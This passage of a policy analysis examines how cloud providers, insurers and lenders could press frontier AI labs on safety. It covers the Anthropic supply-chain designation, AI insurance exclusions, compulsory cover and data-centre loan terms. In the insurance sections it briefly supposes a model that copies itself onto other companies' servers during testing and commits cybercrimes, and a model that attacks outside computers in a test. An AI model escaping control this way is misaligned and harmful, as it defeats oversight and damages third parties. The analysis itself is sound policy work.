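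Microsoft, Google and AWS went on selling Claude outside defence work. Microsoft's lawyers studied the designation and concluded that the company could "continue to work with Anthropic on non-defense related projects", Fortune (2026) reported. *Tech giants say Anthropic tools will remain available for nondefense work* (2026) reports that Google and AWS took the same position on 6 March.

AWS also offered to help defence customers replace Claude with other models on its cloud, as The Hans India's *Amazon Backs Anthropic AI Despite US Defense Ban* reported. AWS could therefore obey the government and lose little business, because its customers would change models without leaving its service. If it had dropped Anthropic completely, it would have lost a major customer and damaged its investment in the company.

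The companies' statements covered sales of Claude and did not mention computing power. The contracts described earlier suggest that supply continued and grew. Anthropic's current commitments to Google and Amazon began after the designation, as did its first agreement with SpaceX, itself a large military contractor. Its commitment to Microsoft later increased. A supplier that feared any association with Anthropic is unlikely to have signed larger contracts, but there could still have been a smaller effect, such as a supplier privately deciding not to expand.

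Some customers were more cautious than the cloud companies. The Decoder reported that several defence contractors told their employees to switch to alternatives such as OpenAI's models. Lockheed Martin expected "minimal impacts" because it did not depend on any one AI supplier. A contractor that uses Claude for both military and civilian work may find it simpler to stop using Claude altogether than to prove that no defence project uses it. Anthropic's business customers would probably have been easier to scare off with informal pressure than its compute providers.

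Anthropic challenged the government in two courts and got opposite results. On 27 August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, set aside a supply chain risk designation made under one statute because that law concerns sabotage or subversion by an adversary, whereas Anthropic had openly enforced terms in its contract. She also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for its public statements (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026).

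On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's separate designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk under another statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. That law covers the risk that a person may "manipulate" a product, and the majority held that training a model to refuse certain tasks was manipulation, even without a malicious motive. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, objected that a contractor would have to accept the defence secretary's demands or risk being labelled a security threat. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* summarises both opinions.

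By mid-November Anthropic had challenged the second ruling. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* says that defence contractors must treat the FASCSA designation as binding until Anthropic wins, and that the California court's injunction against the other designation is permanent.

The appeals court's reasoning could discourage the kind of safety clause discussed earlier. It allows the government to exclude a supplier that might limit a product the military relies on, whatever the supplier's motive. If a cloud company that serves the military also had a contractual right to pause a lab whose model the military uses, officials could argue that this right is a supply-chain risk. The court did not consider such a case. A clause that covered only new training runs would be easier to defend than one that let the provider switch off a model already in use.

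The pressure on Anthropic was meant to remove limits on its models, whereas most of the pressure considered here is meant to add them. The suppliers' response is still relevant, because they had too much at stake to drop Anthropic to please the government, and they would have as much at stake if campaigners asked them to drop it for refusing safety tests. They could also comply with the designation and carry on with everything else once their lawyers had established that it covered only defence work. The case does not show what they would have done if the government had enforced Hegseth's broader claim and made them choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

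### The cases compared

The table sets each case against the six conditions for an effective threat. The entries are judgements, and several rest on one side's account.

| Supplier and target | Could see the conduct | Had a right to act | Could bear the cost | Was hard to replace | Made a clear demand | Others stayed out | Did the target change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon and WikiLeaks | Yes | Probably | Yes | No | No | No | No |
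| Payment companies and WikiLeaks | Yes | Disputed | Yes | Yes | No | Mostly | It paused publishing |
| Amazon and Parler | Yes | Yes | Yes | For about five weeks | Partly | No | Only later, for Apple |
| Microsoft and Unit 8200 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Apparently not | Yes | Apparently not | It appears to have moved its data |
| Card processor and Civitai | Yes | Probably | Yes | Yes | Partly | No, but possible substitutes wanted similar rules | Yes |
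| Cloud companies and Anthropic | Yes | Only for defence work | Not easily | Yes | They made none | No supplier left | No |

Each supplier that cut off a whole customer gave up only a small part of its business. Microsoft stopped providing a few services to one unit and tried to keep the rest of the ministry's business. The cloud companies kept Anthropic, by far the most valuable customer in the table. This fits the earlier argument that a provider will drop a small customer under pressure that would not make it drop a frontier lab. But the targets were also accused of very different things, and Anthropic had a good deal of public support.

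When one cloud company cut off a customer, the disputed activity usually moved to another. Targets changed their conduct when they had no alternative provider, as with Apple and Parler, or when the alternatives wanted the same change, as with Civitai. For AI labs, a shortage of chips may create some of the pressure that the card networks' common rules put on Civitai, but only while the shortage lasts.

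The amount of warning also mattered. Amazon gave Parler less than two days to prepare, and Parler was offline or barely working for weeks. Unit 8200 had seven weeks between the press report and Microsoft's announcement, and seems to have needed only a few days to move its archive. Anthropic would have at least 90 days if SpaceX gave notice, but moving a frontier lab's work is much harder than copying an archive, so a given amount of notice protects it less.

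Each of these cases is well known because a supplier cut off a customer or seemed likely to, so they cannot show how often informal pressure works. Suppose campaigners make 100 demands for cloud companies to drop customers. The companies cut off five customers, two of whom then change their conduct. Someone who studied only the cut-offs would find a success rate of 40 per cent. The rate across all 100 demands would be 2 per cent if the other 95 achieved nothing, or 32 per cent if 30 of the other customers had quietly given in before any cut-off.

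Failed pressure campaigns missing from this section are probably easier to find than missing successful ones. In April 2024, Google employees occupied company offices to demand that it abandon its Nimbus contract. Google dismissed dozens of them and kept the contract. A fair estimate of how often pressure works would need a list of demands compiled without knowing their outcomes, such as every staff petition about a customer at the three largest cloud companies over ten years. Even that list would leave out private requests from investors, lenders and insurers, which may never become public.

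## Liability insurance as a condition on AI development

Unlike a cloud company, an insurer has to pay when a lab it covers harms someone, so it has a reason to care about the lab's safety. Liability insurance covers the compensation and legal costs that a company owes to other people. The company pays a yearly premium, and the insurer pays claims up to an agreed limit. If the insurer thinks a lab is careless, it can put pressure on the lab directly, without going through a compute provider, by charging more, demanding changes or refusing to sell a policy.

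Scholars call the idea "regulation by insurance" and disagree about how often it works. The coverage labs can buy in 2026 is small compared with the harm they might cause.

### How an insurer can make a lab more careful

Before it sells a policy, an insurer can inspect the lab, for example by paying specialists to attack a model and look for faults. It then sets a premium based on what it finds and may require certain precautions as a condition of cover. During the year it can check whether the lab meets those conditions. After an accident it investigates the claim and can refuse to pay if the lab broke the terms. It usually also makes the lab bear the first part of any loss, known as the deductible.

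Some insurers also pay for safety research. Trout (2026) recounts in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that American car insurers funded crash tests and lobbied for compulsory airbags. Insurers profit from this because preventing accidents after they have sold a policy leaves them with fewer claims to pay.

The danger is moral hazard, the weaker incentive to take care once someone else bears the loss. Suppose a lab faces a 1 per cent chance each year of having to pay $1 billion in damages, and a better monitoring system would halve that chance for $4 million a year. Without insurance, the system is worth buying because it saves the lab $5 million a year on average. With full insurance at a fixed premium, it saves the lab nothing. A 10 per cent deductible raises the average saving to only $500,000. But if the insurer cuts the annual premium by $5 million for labs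 that install the system, the lab again has a reason to buy it.

In this example, the insurer has only restored the care the lab would have taken without insurance. Insurance can improve on that only if something was already making the lab too careless.

### When the insurer's influence outweighs moral hazard

Cristian Trout builds a model around this point in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025). He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that helps insurers price AI risk and would probably gain from a law requiring labs to insure. He says that he finished the research before joining and that the company did not pay for it.

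The model starts from the efficient level of care, where spending another dollar on precautions would prevent exactly a dollar of harm. Competition, overconfidence and other distortions cause a company to take less care than that. Insurance lowers care further through moral hazard, but the insurer's inspections, prices and conditions raise it. Insurance reduces harm overall if these measures raise care by more than moral hazard lowers it.

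Trout does not put numbers on these forces, but invented ones make the logic easier to follow. Suppose the efficient level of care is 100 and competition has reduced a lab's care to 60. If moral hazard subtracts 15 and the insurer's conditions add 35, the lab ends at 80, which is better than having no insurance. If the lab had started at 95, the insurer could have added at most 5, and a small amount of moral hazard would have cancelled that out.

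He finds several reasons to think frontier labs start well below 100. They are racing for market share. Each pays for its own safety research while competitors share the benefit, and a disaster at one lab would damage the reputation of all of them. Founders of young technology companies also tend to be optimistic about rare dangers.

Liability also gives too little incentive to companies that would go bankrupt before paying for all the harm they caused, which lawyers call judgment-proof. If a lab has $5 billion and could cause $20 billion of harm, it has a financial reason to prevent only the first $5 billion. An insurer covering the full $20 billion would have a reason to prevent all of it, and could pass that incentive on to the lab through the premium. But the lab has little reason to buy a policy that mostly protects other people. *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies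 Fail* (Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, 2011) found a similar problem with fines for leaking fuel tanks, which small firms could escape through bankruptcy.

Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophes that hurt outsiders, who, unlike customers, can't punish a company for a faulty product by leaving. One of his examples is a model that copies itself to other companies' servers during testing and commits serious cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down.

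Whether an insurer makes the effort depends, in his account, on four things.

Insurers do more for a few large companies than for thousands of small ones, because inspections cost less relative to premiums and large companies can supply better information. Frontier labs fit this pattern well, although overconfident managers tend to buy too little insurance.

Trout's contacts in the industry told him that policies with limits above about $100 million get much more attention. An insurer can sell cheap policies for small, frequent losses and adjust its prices as claims come in, but it can't do that with a loss that might ruin it. Harm that appears decades later, as with asbestos, is hard to control through premiums because the careless company may no longer exist. Risks from fast-changing technology are also hard to control this way because last year's accidents are a poor guide to next year's.

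The effect of liability insurance also depends on the law, because an insurer can save money either by preventing harm or by helping its customer avoid blame for it. If the law is vague, paying lawyers may be cheaper than paying for safety. Trout therefore prefers rules that make a company pay for certain harms even if no one proves negligence.

Specialist insurers do better than general insurers, and mutual insurers, which their policyholders own, have the best record. Members of a mutual pay for each other's accidents, so they have a reason to watch each other.

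An insurer that spends money on making a customer safer may lose that customer to a cheaper competitor the following year. A single insurer for the whole industry keeps more of the benefit, but it could also hold safety back. Courts often judge negligence by comparing a company with others in its industry, so a safety improvement at one lab could make the insurer's other customers look negligent.

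Frontier labs are large customers with serious risks, which should make an insurer attentive. But the technology changes quickly, the law is unsettled, and no specialist insurer is big enough to cover them.

### Evidence from fuel tanks, nuclear power and cyber insurance

The most careful evidence comes from underground fuel tanks at American petrol stations. In the late 1980s, federal rules began to require tank owners to show that they could pay for leaks. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana each set up a state fund that insured owners for a flat fee, typically about $100 per tank a year, whatever the tank's condition. Michigan's fund ran out of money and closed, so from July 1995 tank owners there had to buy private insurance, while Illinois and Indiana kept their funds. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) compared leaks in the three states from 1990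 to 2003.

| Leaks a year per 100 sites | 1990–1994 | 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan (private insurance from 1995) | 6.51 | 2.56 | 3.95 |
| Illinois (state fund) | 5.23 | 2.82 | 2.42 |
| Indiana (state fund) | 3.62 | 1.84 | 1.77 |

Leaks fell everywhere, partly because federal rules were forcing owners to replace or upgrade old tanks. But Michigan's leak rate fell by 1.53 more than Illinois's, nearly a quarter of Michigan's starting rate. Sites closed at almost the same rate in both states, so closures do not explain the difference. Yin and colleagues estimate that private insurance prevented more than 3,000 leaks in eight years and saved about $400 million in cleanup costs.

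Private insurers changed tank owners' behaviour mainly through price. One large insurer charged $185 a year for a new double-walled tank and $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. Over 30 years, an owner who chose a double-walled tank would save over $5,300 in premiums, in present value, and the tank cost only about $3,000 more.

Michigan started with the most leaks, so part of its improvement may have been catching up. A larger difficulty in applying the result to AI is that the study compared private insurance with a state fund that charged everyone the same, not with having no insurance. It shows that prices based on risk reduce moral hazard, but it can't show that insured owners were more careful than uninsured ones would have been. The law also required owners to carry cover, and an insurer could easily check how many walls a tank had. No feature of an AI model is as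 easy to check or as closely tied to the chance of an accident.

Nuclear power is closer to AI in the size of a possible disaster. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies, employs nuclear engineers, inspects power stations and adjusts premiums based on what it finds. Trout reports that by the 1970s insurers expected a serious incident about once in every 400 years of a reactor's operation, while the latest government report at the time put it at once in 20,000. For a country with 100 reactors, the insurers' estimate, which turned out to be roughly right, meant one serious incident every four years, and the government's meant one every 200 years.

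This is good evidence that insurers can estimate a rare danger without much data, but weaker evidence that they made reactors safer. Serious incidents at American plants have fallen by more than 90%, but the government was licensing and inspecting the same plants, and Trout has no comparison group like Illinois. Insurers also stayed out of the industry until the government intervened to get them to offer cover.

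Cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking and data theft, is the least encouraging case. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security convened experts to find ways to expand it, hoping that insurers would discover which precautions worked and reward companies for taking them. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff 2025) concludes that this mostly did not happen. Insurers sent customers long questionnaires, which could establish that a company used encryption but not that it used it properly. Most set premiums by the company's revenue and industry, so better security did little to lower them.

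Cyber insurers had poor data because victims left many attacks unreported and attackers changed their methods. A rise in ransomware (attacks that lock a company's files until it pays) surprised them in 2019 and 2020. Insurers have also had a reason not to collect detailed records of incidents, since people suing their customers might obtain those records. Schwarcz and Wolff expect these problems to recur with AI. Insurers lack the expertise to assess a lab's safety work, and those competing for a growing market will be reluctant to pay for that expertise.

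Trout replies that cyber insurers have improved. They now scan customers' systems continuously instead of relying on a yearly questionnaire, and they agree on requiring a few precautions, such as multi-factor authentication, in which users give a second proof of identity as well as a password. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous insurers with making such precautions standard. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that insurers sometimes require these precautions but doubt that insurers can check how well customers use them. Neither side supports its position with a comparison as good as the one for fuel tanks.

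Trout also points out that cyber insurance is profitable. In 2017, the year of the costly NotPetya attack, American cyber insurers paid out only about 32 per cent of what they collected in premiums. They therefore charged enough in total, but this does not show that their customers became more secure, and Trout concedes that it is little evidence of how well insurers set premiums for individual companies.

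Even crude pricing could give a lab some reason to expand more slowly. If premiums depend only on the size of a lab's business, the lab pays more as it releases more products, but being more careful doesn't lower its premium.

### What insurers offer and exclude in 2026

Most policies on sale before 2026 did not mention AI. Insurers call this "silent" cover, because it is unclear whether the policy would pay for harm caused by an AI system. More than 90 per cent of the AI risk that insurers cover is silent, according to the broker Aon, cited in *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times.

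In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, a body that writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. They attach to commercial general liability policies, the ordinary cover that businesses buy against claims from the public. National Law Review describes what each one removes:

- CG 40 47 removes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation.
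- CG 40 48 removes only personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 removes bodily injury and property damage under cover for a company's products and finished work.

The first form applies to harm "arising out of" generative AI. Courts can read that phrase broadly, so an insurer may not need to show that AI was the only cause, as National Law Review explains. Another insurer, Berkley, has introduced an exclusion it calls "absolute" in several specialist types of policy. It could apply whenever a customer used, developed or failed to control AI.

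By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 generative-AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. These filings are documents sent to state regulators, not policies that customers have bought. AIG and Chubb, two of the largest American insurers, can use the standard exclusions, and an AIG spokesman said the company adopts the standard forms automatically. Bloomberg Law describes the rollout so far as limited.

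Marsh, the largest insurance broker, is trying to stop insurers from excluding AI from their policies. The head of its insurance business, Nick Studer, wrote to leading insurers that doing so would be a "backward step". Marsh would advise clients to buy elsewhere if an insurer excluded AI. Brokers act for the buyers of insurance, so Marsh's position is to be expected, but its size gives the threat some weight. The threat also shows how hard it would be for one insurer to impose a condition on AI companies if its competitors did not.

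The exclusions mainly affect businesses that use AI, and affect the labs only indirectly. For example, a hospital that loses cover for an AI system's mistakes may stop using the system, or ask the lab to agree in its contract to pay for those mistakes. A lab that had made many such agreements would have a stronger reason to prevent mistakes. This effect would be much larger for everyday errors than for the catastrophes that worry people most.

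Other insurers sell policies written specifically for AI. Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million. Insurers often test a system before selling this kind of policy, so even a small policy can lead to outside testing. The premium limits how thorough that testing can be. Technology companies typically pay 0.3 to 3 per cent of the coverage limit for cover against professional errors, according to Trout. On a $50 million policy that is $150,000 to $1.5 million a year, which would not pay for much independent testing of a frontier model. Some of the new policies cover only a named model used for a stated purpose, or exclude "black-box" systems that the customer cannot explain.

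### How much of a $20 billion loss insurance could cover

Anthropic told investors in its registration statement that a catastrophe could be too large for any one insurer to cover, and potentially for "the insurance industry in the aggregate", according to National Law Review. Prospectuses tend to list even remote risks, but insurers say much the same. The head of Testudo, a British company that insures AI risks, told the Wall Street Journal that the largest AI companies would happily buy billions of dollars of cover, but that nobody sells it.

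Trout uses a $20 billion loss as a test because he thinks it is the most any company has managed to insure by combining policies. The table compares that loss with the money that might be available to pay for it.

| Source of money | Amount | Share of a $20 billion loss |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re's largest policy for AI errors | $50 million | 0.25% |
| Roughly where Trout expects insurers to stop offering catastrophe cover | $500 million | 2.5% |
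| Smallest policy he would make compulsory | $2 billion | 10% |
| Anthropic's cash and short-term investments, September 2026 | $131.8 billion | 659% |

A lab would need 400 policies the size of Munich Re's to cover a $20 billion loss, and policies that cover model errors might not pay for a catastrophe. If the lab found $500 million of suitable cover, it would still have to pay the other $19.5 billion itself.

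American property and liability insurers together hold about $1.1 trillion in spare capital and could cover $20 billion with less than 2 per cent of it. But that capital also has to back their other policies, including those for hurricanes, fires and car accidents, and few insurers would risk a large part of their own capital on one lab.

The last row has changed since Trout wrote in December 2025. He thought a $20 billion bill would probably bankrupt the smaller AI start-ups, and that Anthropic might survive by raising more money. By the end of September 2026, Anthropic could have paid that bill and still had $111.8 billion, enough to cover the $70.7 billion it owed suppliers over the following year. A $200 billion loss would have exceeded the money it held. Insurers that specialise in AI estimate the largest companies' potential liabilities at tens, and possibly hundreds, of billions of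 dollars.

### Why a refusal does not stop a lab

A lab that can't buy catastrophe insurance can keep operating without it. No general law requires a frontier lab to insure against the harm its models might do, and training a model does not physically depend on insurance as it does on chips.

The earlier formula for a lab's response to a threat shows how weak this makes the insurer's position. Suppose an insurer offers a lab $500 million of cover if it agrees to the outside tests from the earlier example, which would cost the lab $300 million. If there is a 1 per cent chance each year of a claim that uses up the whole policy, the cover is worth an average of $5 million a year. The lab will turn the offer down, even if it values the policy at several times that amount because it wants to avoid an unexpected loss.

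The premium makes the offer even less attractive. Insurers told Trout they might charge 6 to 10 per cent of the limit for catastrophe cover, or $30 million to $50 million for this policy. A lab that shared the 1 per cent estimate would think this was at least six times the fair price. Small companies sometimes accept a bad price because one accident could ruin them, but a lab with more than $100 billion in cash does not have to.

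Large companies can also insure themselves through a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent. Google and Microsoft both have one. A captive may satisfy a customer that asks to see a certificate of insurance. But the parent controls it, so the captive is unlikely to refuse cover because a model is unsafe.

Insurers' refusal to provide cover has stopped projects in other industries when a third party required the insurance. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost insurers $32.5 billion, many limited terrorism cover or stopped selling it. Major building projects stopped because bank loans often required that cover, and the US government had to intervene. Lenders could similarly require a frontier lab to insure against AI catastrophes. They would have trouble enforcing this while almost nobody sells such cover, and a lab with enough cash could do without the loan.

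Business customers also usually expect an AI developer to carry general liability and cyber insurance before they sign a contract, according to Trout. An insurer could therefore threaten a lab's sales by refusing it these policies unless the lab accepted outside tests. This looks like the most promising way to use insurance as informal pressure, but there is no public example of anyone doing it to a frontier lab. It would fail if another insurer, or the lab's own captive insurer, supplied an acceptable policy.

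If a lab and its insurer do not expect courts to hold the lab responsible for a harm, the lab has no need to insure against it and the insurer has no reason to prevent it. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), comments on proposals for California, argues that insurance is unlikely to make AI companies bear the costs of their actions unless the law makes them liable. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) points out that California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to report risks and safeguards but does not focus on liability for harm. The European Commission has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive.

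### Insurers compete to cover data centres

The insurance industry is excluding AI from its liability policies, but it is very keen to insure AI data centres. Aon calls them "the insurance market's biggest ever opportunity". Studer complains that there is too little insurance capacity for every kind of risk the AI boom creates, but says this is changing.

Insurers have long experience with the fires, floods and cooling failures that can damage a data centre. They know roughly what it would cost to rebuild one and can set the policy limit accordingly. Meta's $18 billion Prometheus site would be an enormous risk for the insurance market to cover, but a single fire is unlikely to destroy all of it. Liability for an AI system has no natural upper limit, because a model can harm people anywhere and the same fault can affect thousands of customers at once.

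Property insurers have influence over compute providers and developers because their refusal to provide cover can hold up a loan. An insurer can insist on better fire protection or a site away from a flood plain, and the developer will probably agree. These demands protect the building and the chips but do not concern what anyone trains there, because how dangerous a model is does not affect the risk of fire.

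A property insurer could refuse to cover a site unless the lab leasing it met a safety standard for its models, as some insurers have refused to cover new coal projects. But it would give up growing business to prevent losses that its policy does not cover. If it also insured the lab's liability, it would have more reason to require the standard, but the AI exclusions give it an easier way to avoid those losses. The credit insurance that banks buy against a borrower's default is a separate product with different incentives.

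### Compulsory cover, a mutual or a government backstop

Trout's main proposal is to make insurance compulsory for the few frontier AI companies. This would be a binding rule rather than informal pressure, but his design is useful because it shows what the present market lacks.

He warns against a broad requirement with a low limit, such as $100 million for every company that develops or uses AI. Insurers would exclude catastrophes, compete on price and wait to see what claims came in, while the largest labs would use their own captive insurers. He would instead require at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes only, including chemical or biological attacks and failures of critical infrastructure. Labs could not use captive insurers, and insurers would need a high rating for financial strength.

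Ordinary insurers would probably not sell such policies, as Trout expects. The law, if applied literally, could then stop frontier development, which he does not want. He would prefer the labs to form a mutual insurer. If they didn't, the government could make insurance companies cover the risk together through a joint underwriting association, probably at a higher premium. The nuclear industry uses both arrangements for different risks.

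The labs could also set up a mutual without any law requiring it. If five labs each contributed $2 billion, a single $20 billion loss would use up the whole $10 billion fund and leave half the loss unpaid. Trout accepts that sharing the cost does not work very well for disasters this rare and large. He thinks the benefit would come from the inspections, because each lab would have $2 billion at risk from the others' mistakes.

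Since its members are competitors, the mutual would need inspectors who kept each lab's secrets, much like the independent assessor in a compute contract. It would also have to decide how to handle a careless member. It could not exclude a lab arbitrarily, because American law exempts insurers from many competition rules but not from the ban on boycotts. A lab that expected strict inspections could decline to join, so a voluntary mutual might attract the labs that need it least.

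Some people in the industry want the US government to pay for losses above a certain size. This would encourage private insurers to cover smaller losses and make victims more likely to receive compensation. But a free guarantee would create moral hazard on a very large scale, because taxpayers would cover the largest losses from a lab's decisions. The government could charge each lab a premium based on its risk, but nobody, including private insurers, yet knows how to measure that risk reliably.

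Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* argues that neither compensation nor insurance can deter the largest harms. Once damages would bankrupt a company and exhaust its insurance, the company has no further financial reason to care how much worse the accident could be. The article suggests punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation. Courts would have to impose them after a smaller accident that could have been much worse, because nobody could pay for the catastrophe itself.

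Geistfeld notes in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that stricter liability makes many people pay for insurance twice. They already have health or other insurance, and they pay again through higher prices when companies must insure the same injuries. This objection is strongest for ordinary injuries and weaker for a catastrophe that victims' own policies exclude or that their insurers could not afford to cover.

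Schwarcz and Wolff would rather have regulators require companies to report AI harms and carry out audits and tests. They cite computer security, a problem the United States waited for insurers to solve. California first required companies to disclose data breaches in 2002, and Congress did not pass a general law on reporting attacks on critical infrastructure until 2022. Trout also supports disclosure rules, partly because insurers need the data. He and his critics disagree mainly about how much insurers would do with the data.

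### Directors' cover

David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a new White House task force on AI, wrote on social media that an insurer could, in some circumstances, use an AI company's internal report of a safety problem to deny directors-and-officers cover. This insurance protects a company's leaders if someone sues them personally over how they ran it. AI companies are to make such reports under a voluntary agreement on safety controls.

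For example, an engineer might report that a model attacked outside computers during a test, and the chief executive might release it anyway. If the model then caused serious damage and shareholders sued, the insurer might argue that the chief executive had known about the danger and hidden it when the company renewed its policy. If a court agreed, the chief executive could lose coverage. An executive has much more to fear from losing coverage than a company with $100 billion in the bank does, so this threat could work where a refusal to insure the lab would not.

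That depends on the policy's wording, though, and a lab could often promise to pay its leaders' legal costs and damages itself. American company law limits such promises, especially when a director has acted in bad faith, but they would still cover many ordinary cases.

The suggestion could also discourage the reports it relies on. If executives can lose their insurance over a written warning, they have a reason to prefer that nobody writes one. Similarly, in cyber insurance, lawyers provided by insurers have sometimes stopped outside investigators from giving the company their findings, in case the findings became evidence of negligence. An insurer could avoid discouraging reports by offering directors better terms if the lab reported problems promptly and acted on them.

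## Lenders and the debt behind data centres

Few developers can build a large data centre without borrowing, whereas a lab can train a model without catastrophe insurance. Lenders study a project before they commit money, and they can refuse it or set conditions. In the best-documented cases, they did so to protect themselves from losses. Their decisions changed who rented or financed a data centre, but construction went ahead.

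### How a data centre gets its money

A developer normally sets up a separate company, called a project company, to own a single site. The project company signs a long lease with a tenant and borrows against the rent. If the project fails, the lenders can usually claim the site and the lease but not the developer's other property. The lenders care a great deal about whether the tenant can pay for the whole term, because the rent repays the loan.

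The project company starts with a construction loan that lasts a few years. A handful of banks promise the full amount and then syndicate it, selling most of it in pieces to other banks and investors. The original banks earn fees for arranging the loan, and selling most of it frees up their capacity to lend again. Once the building is finished and the tenant is paying rent, the project company can replace the construction loan with longer-term debt, often bonds.

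At the sites Oracle is developing for OpenAI, Oracle rents the buildings and OpenAI rents from Oracle, so OpenAI's money passes through Oracle and the project company before it reaches the lenders. The debt does not appear on Oracle's balance sheet, according to *Oracle's Deluge of AI Debt Pushes Wall Street to the Limit*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times.

Lenders may also want a stronger company to guarantee the tenant's payments. In Hubbard, Texas, Nexus Data Centers is building a campus for Anthropic with a $14 billion bridge loan, which the banks plan to replace with bonds. Google was to receive a stake of about 20 per cent in return for guaranteeing Anthropic's rent and power payments, according to Realtid's *Bankernas AI-larm*, a Swedish article that draws on the Financial Times. The guarantee takes effect only when the building is complete, so investors bear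 the risk of delays and extra costs until then. After that, the lenders will have less reason to care how Anthropic behaves, because Google must pay them if Anthropic does not.

Companies often finance the chips separately from the building, as in Hubbard. Chips lose value much faster than buildings, so lenders want their money back sooner and look for customer contracts that will cover the repayments.

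### What one chip loan requires

In May 2026 CoreWeave, the neocloud that supplies OpenAI, arranged to borrow up to $3.1 billion to buy chips for particular customers. The *Credit Agreement* (2026) is public, but the company blacked out the customers' names and some commercial details.

The borrower is a subsidiary that exists only for this purpose. It owns the chips and collects the customers' payments, and its parent guarantees the debt. The subsidiary could draw the money in instalments until September 2026 and must repay it by November 2031. The interest rate is 4.5 percentage points above an overnight lending benchmark, according to CoreWeave's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026).

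| Subject | What the lenders require |
|---|---|
| Income | At least 1.35 times the loan payments, measured over three months |
| Insurance | Proof of cover before each instalment |
| Information | Monthly construction reports, quarterly operating reports and inspections on request |
| Customer contracts | Lenders' consent before the borrower ends, suspends or changes an important contract in a way that could do it serious harm |
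| Other business | No cloud services except under the agreed customer contracts |
| Law | Compliance with rules on sanctions, bribery, money laundering, data protection and the environment |

None of the borrower's continuing duties or the events that would put it in default concern the safety of AI models. The closest term is a general duty to obey the law. If a statute required CoreWeave to check its customers' safety tests, a serious failure to do so could also breach the loan. Without such a statute, the lenders have no contractual reason to ask about the tests.

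The agreement discourages CoreWeave from cutting off a customer. If the customer contracts end completely before their term is up, the lenders can demand the whole loan back at once. If CoreWeave suspends the contracts, the borrower has 90 days to find a similar contract with a comparable customer. These rules apply "for any reason", which would include a cut-off over safety. Early repayment can also bring a penalty of 2 per cent in the second year, or $62 million on the full amount.

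Even a short pause in a customer's payments could cause trouble. Suppose one customer provides all of the borrower's income, $150 million over three months, and loan payments for that period are $100 million, so the ratio of income to loan payments is 1.5. If a safety dispute stops the customer's payments for one month, income falls to $100 million and the ratio to 1.0. The agreement allows the parent company to cover the shortfall with $35 million of its own money. If the customer paid its rent into a third-party account during the dispute, as suggested earlier, the shortfall would probably be the same unless the lenders agreed to count that money.

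CoreWeave may therefore need its lenders' approval to carry out a threat against a lab, or even to add a clause to a customer contract that lets it pause the lab's work. The lenders could agree, especially if another customer were waiting for the chips, but they would judge the request by its effect on repayment.

For much of 2026, lenders were competing for CoreWeave's business. In March it closed an $8.5 billion loan, the first backed by AI chips to receive an investment-grade credit rating. Lenders offered more money than the company wanted, according to Latham & Watkins (2026), a law firm that worked on the deal. In August it closed a $2.6 billion loan that lasts about five years, although the customer contracts behind it average three (CoreWeave, 2026). Those lenders were betting that CoreWeave could rent out ageing chips for another two years. In that market, a bank that insisted on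 safety tests could easily have lost the deal to one that did not.

### Oracle's loans and the Abilene expansion

Oracle had more difficulty. It has a lower credit rating and more debt than the richest technology companies, and much of its expected revenue depends on OpenAI. In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that the main backer of Oracle's largest data centres, worried about Oracle's debts and AI spending, would not finance a $10 billion site in Michigan. Oracle's shares fell, according to Semafor's *Oracle stock falls over US data center funding troubles* (2025).

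The banks had a related problem with $38 billion of loans for two other campuses, in Shackelford County, Texas, and Port Washington, Wisconsin. Vantage Data Centers was building both for Oracle, which would use them to supply OpenAI. JPMorgan Chase, the Japanese bank MUFG and other lenders had promised the money and wanted to sell much of the debt to other institutions, but many of the usual buyers already held as much Oracle debt as their rules allowed.

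A concentration limit caps how much a bank or fund may lend to one borrower or sector. Suppose a bank will risk at most $1 billion on Oracle and already holds $800 million of loans that depend on Oracle's rent. It can take only $200 million of the next loan, no matter how safe the project looks or how much interest it pays. The cap applies even though the loans go to different developers, because a failure at Oracle could hurt every project.

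The Vantage loans totalled $38 billion, so the banks needed many buyers. Vantage told the Wall Street Journal that more than 50 lenders took part and that the banks had placed most of the debt by the end of 2025. Split evenly among 50 lenders, the loans would have come to $760 million each. But The Decoder's *Building AI data centers is becoming a stress test for banks* cites a May 2026 Financial Times report that JPMorgan and MUFG had spent months trying to spread the loans, and that some banks had offered discounts to buyers outside the banking industry. Vantage had a reason to present the sale as a success, and even if the banks had placed most of the debt, several billion dollars could have remained unsold.

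The unsold loans used up the banks' capacity to finance Oracle's next projects. In Abilene, Texas, the developer Crusoe had borrowed about $10 billion to build the original OpenAI site and wanted to expand it. Lenders balked at financing the expansion with Oracle as the tenant. Crusoe leased the expansion to Microsoft instead, according to people familiar with the matter cited by Hindustan Times.

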